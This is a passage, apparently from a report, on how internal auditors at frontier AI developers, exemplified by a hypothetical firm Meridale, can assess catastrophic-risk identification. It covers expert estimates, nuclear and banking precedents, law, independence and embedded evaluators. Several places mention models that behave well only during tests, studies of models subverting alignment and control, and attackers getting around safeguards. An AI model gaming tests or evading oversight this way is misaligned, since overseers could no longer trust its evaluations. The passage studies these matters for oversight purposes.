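Such a rule may leave a board with 15 high findings and no idea where to start. To rank them, the auditors ask how many other safeguards would still stop the harm, whether those could fail for the same reason, and how soon the next release is. The finding about the untested version ranks first because the only other safeguard, a filter on the model's answers, was also tuned to the older version.

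### The steps that need no losses

Even when a risk has never caused a loss, auditors can check who owns it, how people estimated it and whether warnings reach someone who can act.

Meridale's risk register has five entries for catastrophic risks. The auditors check whether each entry's owner still works there and has the authority to delay a release. The owner of the entry for theft of model weights left in August.

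Next, the auditors test the recorded reasoning by giving the file behind the "3 in 100,000" estimate to an analyst who didn't work on it. She can get anything from 1 to 20 in 100,000, because the risk staff didn't record how many users they assumed. Curtis and Carey advise companies to document their reasons whenever they use judgment to adjust data, and it makes sense to do the same when an estimate rests on judgment alone.

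To test escalation, a model tester falsely reports on a Friday evening that the newest model has given a beginner working help with a pathogen. The report takes 31 hours to reach anyone with the power to withdraw the model. The auditors had told the chief executive about the exercise in advance so that nobody would shut down the hospital service in response.

These tests also stay valid for longer than technical ones. Gomez and colleagues rate how quickly different kinds of assurance go out of date at an AI developer. They find that governance audits last longest and audits of the models themselves go out of date fastest, as people find new ways around the safeguards. But model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, so an audit function that did only governance audits could establish who is responsible for a danger without anyone having measured it.

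### Evidence to use in place of losses

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and chose ten that can handle harm to society and unlikely but very serious events. They say these techniques will not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI, and that companies should combine several of them and also test their models for dangerous abilities.

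Scenario analysis is the most familiar technique. Staff describe how a disaster could unfold and examine each step. Koessler and Schuett distinguish this from the fishbone method, in which people start from the disaster and repeatedly ask how it might occur. An auditor can verify a scenario's assumptions, though not that the scenario will happen. Meridale's scenario for laboratory orders assumes, as its last safeguard, that DNA suppliers check every order. The auditors know of published research showing a way past those checks, but the scenario's author had never seen it.

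Expert estimates give a number, which scenarios usually don't. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique, in which experts give separate forecasts and the organizers collect and compare them, usually over several rounds. The auditors can check how Meridale chose the experts, whether any would profit from a release, and what each answered before seeing the others' views.

Auditors should also check how a risk model combines expert estimates. Meridale's model uses a 1 in 100 yearly chance that a group with access to the model attempts a biological attack. Six experts had answered 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300, 1 in 100, 1 in 100, 1 in 30 and 1 in 10. The median is 1 in 100, but the mean is about 1 in 38, which would make the estimated risk 2.6 times as high. Either choice is defensible, so the auditors want proof that Meridale chose the median before seeing the answers. They would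 also like the board to see all six answers, because the hundredfold disagreement between experts is more informative than either average.

Some people would test the experts on questions that events will soon settle. This weeds out bad forecasters, but it can't show whether events an expert rates at "1 in 10,000" really happen that rarely. Checking that would take tens of thousands of such forecasts, so the method fails for much the same reason as the event-free record.

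Tests of the model's abilities and safeguards have the advantage that people can repeat them. If testers make 3,000 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of 3 / 3,000, or 1 in 1,000 per attempt. Meridale can make that many attempts in a week. But if users make 50,000 similar attempts a year, this bound still allows for 50 successes. It also assumes that real attackers use the same methods as the testers, but attackers keep trying new ones. The auditors can confirm that the tested version is the released one, that staff set the pass mark in advance and that nobody discarded failed runs.

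The last substitute is precursor events, or near misses, in which part of a disaster happens but not all of it. Curtis and Carey list near misses among the data companies can use, and Luttenton and colleagues want boards to see them as a trend. In October, someone at Meridale mistakenly switched off the biological filter for six hours. The filter normally blocks about 200 dangerous requests a month, or one every 3.6 hours, so one or two probably got through. The auditors search the logs and find one such request that the model answered.

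A rising number of reported near misses may mean that danger has increased or that staff are reporting more honestly. In COSO's 2026 survey, only 20% of respondents reported high psychological safety in leadership discussions, and people who are afraid to speak up will presumably not report their own mistakes. Auditors should therefore compare reported near misses with the system logs. At Meridale, the logs record three similar lapses, but staff had reported only one.

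### Models that put the pieces together

Researchers have begun to combine such evidence into full risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, to set out attack scenarios and estimate the risk when attackers have no help from AI. It then estimates how each part of the risk changes with an AI model's results on hacking tests such as Cybench and BountyBench. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines the parts into a range of outcomes. The related *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites older research on probabilistic risk analysis and on expert judgment about critical infrastructure.

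This approach suits auditors because they can check each part separately. Ordinary cyberattacks have a loss history, so auditors can compare the starting estimate with real incidents. Translating a test score into a change in risk is mostly judgment, so auditors should focus on that step. The researchers also worked out how much each factor contributes to the overall uncertainty, which an auditor could use to decide where to begin.

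People and language models both produced estimates, which were then compared. Using language models makes it much easier to update a risk model for every release. But agreement between the models and the people is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models learned from what people wrote and may repeat their mistakes. So few people have attempted a large-scale biological attack that even an estimate of the risk from attackers without AI would rest mainly on opinion.

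### Why nuclear regulators kept their models

Nuclear engineers have also had few disasters to learn from. The Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen and published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, estimated that each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per year. American power reactors had by then run for a few hundred reactor-years in total. That record alone could show only that the yearly chance was below about 1 in 100 for each reactor.

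Rasmussen's team estimated the odds of a meltdown by breaking the accident into parts. They used event trees, which trace what could follow a failure, and fault trees, which trace the combinations of faults that could cause one. Meltdowns are rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough to provide data on their failure rates. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the main and backup cooling each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three happen together once in 10 million years. If a flood or a shared power supply makes the backup fail half the time when the main system does, they happen together once in 200,000 years, which is 50 times as often.

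The total was the weakest part of the study. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling. The study had drawn attention to this sort of small leak and human error, so the accident improved the method's reputation.

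In 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake but caught it in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo warning about it, but the company did not pass the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island. The NRC has since run a program that calculates how close events at working plants came to damaging the core.

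There is still reason to doubt the totals. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years and had five core meltdowns, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, several times worse than 1 in 20,000, although the comparison mixes very different designs and a single tsunami caused the three at Fukushima. The method has lasted largely because regulators use it to find weak points and compare repairs, and combine it with fixed engineering rules instead of relying on the total alone.

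Meridale can copy the search for shared causes and the careful study of near misses, but it has no stable parts list to work from. A valve of a given type behaves much the same for decades, whereas attackers adapt and a new model may fail in new ways. Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees and event trees are too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, which involve economic and political forces as well as technical faults.

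### Why bank regulators dropped theirs

Banks had far more data than either nuclear engineers or AI developers, but their models fared worse. Rules that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 2004 let large banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against operational losses, such as those from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. (Capital is the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses.) The model had to cover a loss so large that the bank would exceed it in only one year in 1,000.

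Banks generally needed at least five years of their own loss records, which they supplemented with scenarios and other banks' losses. They had thousands of small losses but very few very large ones, so they fitted a curve to the small losses and extended it to estimate the large ones. Two curves could fit the records about equally well and still produce very different estimates for the worst year in 1,000. Banks also had a reason to prefer the lower estimate, because it meant holding less capital, which is expensive.

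In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abandoning the approach, citing its complexity and the wide differences between banks' methods, which made results hard to compare. Its final reforms, in 2017, replaced the models with a standard formula based on the size of a bank's business and its average losses over ten years, though national regulators may leave the losses out. Banks still collect loss data and run scenarios to manage these risks, but the Committee no longer wanted the models to set the capital requirement.

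Lack of data was only part of the trouble, since nuclear engineers had even fewer disasters to study. Regulators had also tied money directly to a single uncertain number that the banks calculated themselves. Meridale is close to repeating this when a manager approves a release because "3" is less than "10". It also can't use the banks' solution, because a regulator can't base a simple formula on catastrophes that an AI developer hasn't had, and setting money aside would not reverse any deaths.

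The auditors therefore recommend that the board keep its numerical limit, because applying it showed that four releases together would be too risky. However, the board should stop treating a figure below the limit as sufficient on its own. Before each release, managers would also have to show that no single known failure could disable all the safeguards. A reviewer can check that claim by trying to find such a failure, which is much easier than checking an estimate of "3 in 100,000".

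### Whether the audit gives false comfort

Someone could accept all this and still think the audit does more harm than good. Directors who read that a process is "effective" may feel safer, although the auditors have learned almost nothing about the chance of a disaster. Managers can also quote the report to regulators. Power's complaint that documented controls comfort people applies especially strongly here, because directors will have no run of ordinary losses from which to learn that they were wrong.

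The case for auditing these risks anyway is that people can find bad processes. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that internal auditors could identify ineffective risk management and give the board a more accurate understanding of the current level of risk. He also acknowledges that senior managers may capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individuals can recognize an ineffective practice. His claim about ineffective practices is well supported, and Meridale's departed risk owner and 31-hour delay are examples. He is too hopeful about what auditors can tell the board about the level of risk, because for catastrophes they can mostly just correct a board that wrongly thinks it knows that level.

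The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider passes and failures separately. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all developers have a serious hidden danger, and that a process audit would pass 90% of the safe developers and, because the danger is hidden, 70% of the dangerous ones. A developer that passes then has a 44% chance of being dangerous, down from 50%, while one that fails has a 75% chance. The audit is therefore useful mainly when a developer fails it, and a pass should change our estimate of the danger very little.

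A board takes false comfort from an audit if it treats a pass as being as informative as a fail. This becomes dangerous when the board relaxes other precautions because of a pass, for example by canceling outside tests or approving a faster release schedule. A board that would do this might be better off without the audit.

So Meridale's auditors don't give an overall grade for catastrophic risk. They report what they tested and what failed, and write: "We give no assurance that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. We know of no audit procedure that could provide it." The head of communications asks them to move this statement to an appendix, but the chief audit executive keeps it on the first page.

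## Setting up the audit inside a frontier AI developer

Meridale's chief audit executive could refuse the head of communications because only the board can remove a chief audit executive there. The auditors could also read system logs and borrow a model tester. Current law largely lets real developers decide whether to set up such a team.

### What the law requires

Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice comes closest to requiring internal audit. A company that signs the Code assigns responsibility for systemic risk throughout the organization. One of the roles is assurance, which means telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk are adequate. The Code suggests giving this role to a chief audit executive or head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent". Gomez and colleagues read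 this as covering how the company identifies risks, and note that the Code lets the company decide who does the work.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, while Meta declined. The word "equivalent" is a weak point because a company could argue that a small compliance team qualifies even if it reports to the managers it checks. A regulator could test that argument by asking who can dismiss the team's leader.

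California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and its use of outside assessors. The law doesn't require an internal audit function or an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Earlier drafts of both bills required yearly outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

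California's SB 53 still strengthens an auditor's position. A large developer that breaks its published framework now also breaks the law, so Standard 9.1 requires the chief audit executive to understand how the company manages the risk of doing so.

The law also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and to share these reports with directors at least once a quarter. An auditor can check the risk register against these reports, because each one describes a danger that somebody inside the company had already noticed.

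### What a stock exchange listing adds

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, which they can outsource to a firm other than their external auditor. Nasdaq has no such rule. It proposed one in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected.

| Rule | Must the company have internal auditors? | Must they examine catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 8 (voluntary) | It needs internal audit or an equivalent | Yes, as part of systemic risk |
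| California's SB 53 | No | No, though the company must manage it |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | No, though the company must manage it |
| New York Stock Exchange | Yes | Not specifically |
| Nasdaq | No | No |

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It had applied to list on Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so its listing did not require it to have internal auditors.

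Federal law requires a listed company's managers to report each year on their controls over financial reporting, after a grace period for newly listed companies. Most large companies find this hard to do without an internal audit team. But a team hired for that purpose could spend all its time on financial reporting, such as checking that revenue is recorded in the right quarter. A director who hears that the company "has internal audit" should therefore ask what the team's plan covers.

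The prospectus also describes how Anthropic oversees risk. A team tests each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and a board safety and risk committee helps oversee safety and security (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Under Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether risk assessments are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

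The testers, the chief executive and the scaling officer all belong to management, so the committee would still need somebody independent, such as an internal auditor, to tell it whether their assessments are sound.

Sharma suggests that a company calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before it approves a launch. Auditors could use this calculation as a test. Suppose Meridale's finance staff find that the company would run out of cash on day 70. Its safety committee has the authority to stop a release, but its members would know that a long stop might close the company. The auditors should report this as a weakness in the safeguard, even though the written rules are clear.

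### Which developers have internal auditors

Schuett wrote in 2024 that, based only on public information, no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its parent company, Alphabet, has internal auditors who report to a board committee. But this doesn't show that they examine how Google DeepMind looks for dangerous abilities in its models.

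Outsiders can't easily tell whether internal audit at OpenAI or Anthropic covers catastrophic risk either. A job advertisement for an internal auditor wouldn't show this, because the auditor might work only on financial controls. The best evidence would be the internal audit charter and the list of audits completed in the past year, but companies rarely publish the list, so the answer is unknown. A board or regulator could find out quickly by asking for both documents.

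### Schuett's argument and the limits he concedes

Schuett writes that most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they want to hear. The head of risk reports how large the company's risks are, and the chief audit executive reports how far the board can trust that account, for example by explaining that the method behind it is flawed.

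He gives four reasons why a developer's tests of its own models may mislead the board. The company may never have tested for a particular ability. Laboratory results may not hold in real use. The testers are often the people who built the model and want to release it. Most tests record what a model does but not why, so a model that behaved well only during tests could pass them.

Auditors can help most with the abilities that the company hasn't tested. Schuett suggests examining how the company decides which tests to run, and learning from an industry group what other developers test for. At Meridale, the auditors might find that two rivals test whether a model can get past DNA suppliers' checks, but Meridale doesn't. This comparison takes a few days, but it fails when every developer has overlooked the same danger. That is quite possible because researchers in the industry read the same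 papers and often change employers.

Schuett also proposes that internal auditors receive concerns from employees. An engineer may be afraid to raise a concern with a research lead who wants to release a model, and may be unwilling to send secret information to a regulator or a journalist. Internal auditors work inside the company but are independent of the research lead. But if employees report colleagues to the auditors, others may become more guarded in ordinary audit interviews, so Meridale has an auditor who doesn't conduct those interviews receive the concerns.

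He concedes that an audit function slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that delayed it by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, and cites the roughly $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is less helpful for catastrophic risk. Investors punished an error that everyone could see, but a company that skips a biological test will usually suffer no loss, so its managers may see no benefit in delaying a release to run one.

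Schuett's other concessions, about managers capturing the auditors and about the auditors' ability, correspond to the IIA's standards on independence and competence. He does not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and thinks regulation may eventually have to require internal audit.

### Four choices and what they cost

According to Gomez and colleagues, a developer would have to decide what to audit, who should conduct the audits, how often to conduct them and what information auditors may see. The table summarizes the first two decisions.

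| Option | What the company gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the models | The most direct evidence about dangerous abilities | Scarce specialists, repeated testing and delayed releases |
| Audit the surrounding systems | Evidence that access controls, monitoring and incident response work in real use | Moderate expense and some disruption |
| Audit governance | A check on who makes decisions and what they know | Little money, but technical failures can escape notice |
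| Use employees | Continuity, and secrets stay inside the company | Fixed salaries, a slow start and doubts about independence |
| Use an outside firm | A quick start with experienced auditors | More sharing of secrets and less knowledge of the company |
| Keep an internal leader and hire specialists | Inside knowledge combined with outside expertise | Time spent coordinating, and possible confusion over who owns a finding |

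An audit of risk identification is mostly a governance audit, so it belongs to the cheapest group. However, Gomez and colleagues warn that good governance on paper can hide technical failure. The American credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures in 2017, but attackers got in through a known flaw that nobody had fixed. At Meridale, an ordinary auditor could confirm that somebody reviews each product plan, but it took a model tester to see why a plan to order laboratory supplies was dangerous.

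Gomez and colleagues favor having an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did. It had fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Starting with an outside firm and bringing the work in-house later would suit a young developer with no auditors, although the firm would quickly learn which of the company's safeguards are weakest. The firm may also hope to sell the company other services, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

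#### How often to audit

Companies usually audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues also describe reviews that take six to eight weeks and provide limited assurance. They cite a gap of about 110 days between major model releases.

If auditors start a short review on the day a model is released, they finish 42 to 56 days later. With 110 days between releases, their report then describes the newest model for 54 to 68 days. Meridale releases something every 60 days, so the report would describe its newest release for only 4 to 18 days. If Meridale ordered one such review a year, that would be at most 18 days in 365, or about 5% of the time.

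Reviewing every release takes a lot of staff time. Two auditors working 40 hours a week for seven weeks spend 560 hours on one review. Reviewing all four of Meridale's major releases next year would take 2,240 hours, more than one full-time auditor can work in a year. It would also take time from the staff who answer the auditors' questions, many of whom also test the models.

It makes more sense to audit the process for finding risks once a year than at every release, since that process changes more slowly than the models do. The auditors can add a short review after an incident or a surprising test result. For each ordinary release, they can check in a day or two that the process ran.

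Software can also check some controls continuously. A program that sent an alert whenever Meridale's biological filter was off would have revealed the lapses that staff didn't report. Someone has to build the program, protect the data it collects and check that it works. Since it detects only known kinds of failure, it would do very little to help auditors find risks that the developer has missed.

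#### What auditors may see

The IIA expects internal auditors to have unrestricted access to whatever their work requires. At a frontier AI developer, that could include model weights, and each additional person with access adds another way for the weights to be stolen.

Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four types. Structural information includes organization charts and board minutes. Procedural information describes how staff are supposed to work, while operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows how they work in practice. Technical information includes logs, test results and model weights, and is the most dangerous to share.

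This trade-off is much easier to manage in an audit of risk identification than in most other audits. Meridale's auditors found the three missing risks in a contract, a product plan and the board's minutes, and a copy of the weights would not have helped them. Even auditors examining theft mainly need the records of who opened the files.

Restricting operational information would weaken the audit most. Managers may want to withhold interviews and internal messages because they contain embarrassing details, but without them an auditor learns only how the company is supposed to find risks. Where technical evidence is necessary, the company can let auditors read it for a limited time in a monitored room. If it refuses, the auditors should give only limited assurance and state what they could not see.

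### Independence under a founder's control

Standard 7.1 requires the chief audit executive to confirm to the board, at least once a year, that the internal audit function is independent. The executive must also report any interference and the response to it. The board can hardly protect the auditors from management if a founder both runs the company and controls the board.

Anthropic has tried to prevent this. After the listing, a special share gives a company belonging to its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. An auditor there would be better protected than at an ordinary founder-controlled company, because the founders' votes don't decide most of the board seats.

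Management could still influence an auditor in several ways. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie, so he could have decided a split vote on dismissing a chief audit executive, even though he is the person most exposed to the auditor's findings.

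Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Sharma reports that outside shareholders need at least 10% of a defined group of votes, held for a year, to enforce the trust agreement, so they can't easily defend the trust in court. Anthropic's arrangement could fail in the kind of dispute it was designed for, even after working well for years.

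OpenAI had such a dispute in 2023. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. They had the formal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. A chief audit executive who relied on that board for protection would have lost that protection within a week.

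Schuett says it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed. It might have helped by keeping a dated record of what executives told the directors, which could have supported the board's complaint or shown that it was unfair. Either result would have been more useful than arguing over what people remembered.

Standard 7.1 covers the auditors' independence from management but not the directors' independence from the founder. Suppose Meridale's founder holds 60% of the votes and can replace any director at short notice. If the chief audit executive reports to the board, meets privately with it every quarter and faces no interference, they can truthfully confirm that the audit function is independent, even though the founder controls who sits on the board.

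Meridale can reduce this danger by giving the chief audit executive a fixed term and requiring 60 days' notice of dismissal, with a written reason sent to every director and the external auditor. The founder could still suppress a finding, but it would take longer, and the directors and external auditor would see it happening.

In a company with separate audit and safety committees, the chief audit executive usually reports to the audit committee, whose members tend to know about accounting. A finding about biological safeguards could therefore reach directors who don't understand it, while the safety committee hears only from management. The internal audit charter should require that such findings go to both committees.

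### Competence in testing models

Under Standard 3.1, internal auditors may take on only work for which they have, or can obtain, the necessary competence. The chief audit executive must ensure that the team as a whole has the skills its charter calls for, or get them elsewhere. At least one person on the engagement has to understand AI models, though not every auditor does.

Schuett found few candidates who knew both AI and internal audit. He suggests that developers hire some auditors and teach them about AI, and hire some AI governance specialists and teach them auditing. He adds that no established audit method for frontier AI existed in 2024, so either group would have had to develop one while using it.

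Meridale's chief audit executive plants six errors in an old report on a model and gives it to the team as a test. Three are record-keeping errors, such as a wrong version number, and three are technical. The two auditors find all the record-keeping errors but none of the technical ones. The borrowed model tester finds two technical errors and one record-keeping error. Together they find five of the six. All three miss that the model had no internet access during the test, although customers' models have it.

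The exercise shows what each person contributes and that the team still has a gap. Without the exercise, the chief audit executive would have had only certificates and job titles to judge the team by, and might have sent the two auditors to review biological tests on their own.

Hiring Meridale's own testers would close the gap, but the IIA presumes that auditors are not objective about work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Meridale makes about six releases a year, so some of what a former tester knows will be out of date before they can audit the testing team. A tester from another company would not have to wait, but may have to keep that company's information confidential. Meridale can let its former testers audit other teams immediately and borrow outsiders for the work the former testers cannot yet audit.

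### Outside assessors inside the company

Developers have recently begun to let outside researchers work in their offices. The older practice was to give them a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is using it internally. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can see those procedures by testing the model alone.

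In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and names two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

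OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of the promise. He finds it plausible that the program meets a separate pledge to work with outside evaluators, which AI companies made in an accord with the White House.

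Two of OpenAI's assessors have published descriptions of their pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert OpenAI's methods of aligning and controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation.

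| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may they see? | Roughly what an employee can see | What falls within an agreed scope | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, on site |
| What may they publish? | Their results, with redactions that Anthropic can require | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of their work | Their independent assessment |
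| Do they look for missing risks? | They could, but their two reports of November 5 concern one known risk | Only within one known kind of risk | Partly, because they review which behaviors the tests cover |

Transluce's work is the most like an audit of risk identification, though only in one narrow area. A review of the scope of OpenAI's alignment tests could reveal whether they omit some form of deception. It would not show whether OpenAI had overlooked a risk to hospitals or a risk from laboratory orders, because those risks are outside the scope of alignment testing.

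METR's two reports show that an outside team can find a great deal but may be able to reveal little of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's account of the danger from AI that does AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An internal auditor could have raised the same doubt with the board but could not have published it.

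The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the important ones, so readers know what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of how well the evidence supports its conclusions.

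*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an outside audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems over a limited period. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

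Such a scale would help a board compare a six-week visit with months of broad access. But it mainly grades the strength of the evidence, and a director could mistake a high level for broad coverage, so the board should check what an audit covered before looking at its level. For example, an outside team might establish beyond serious doubt that Meridale's biological filter works without ever asking who reviews new contracts.

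### Relying on the assessors' work

Standard 9.5 requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with other providers of assurance and consider relying on their work. An executive who relies on that work must document why, and remains responsible for the internal auditors' conclusions. So Meridale's chief audit executive can't tell the board that a risk is under control merely because a respected outside team has worked at the company.

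The executive checks who chose the outside team's scope, what the team asked to see and didn't get, and whether managers changed anything before publication. If an outside report has redactions, internal auditors with access to the full version can tell the board whether the public version summarizes it fairly. That would take a few days, and no outsider can do it. The outside team can warn the public about a danger, which internal auditors normally can't do.

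Schuett warns that directors can reach false conclusions when several assurance providers work separately. For instance, directors may believe that a safety framework is effective without knowing that the company never put parts of it into practice. He recommends that the providers use the same terms and thresholds and combine their reports where they can.

Meridale's chief audit executive therefore makes a table of the five catastrophic risks on the register and asks who has tested the safeguards against each. Outside researchers have tested two, and a security certifier has tested one. Nobody has tested the other two, although three reports had led the directors to believe that outsiders were checking everything. The executive also asks each provider whether it examined how the five risks got onto the register and whether any were missing. None had, because Meridale had given them all the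 list and asked them to start from there.
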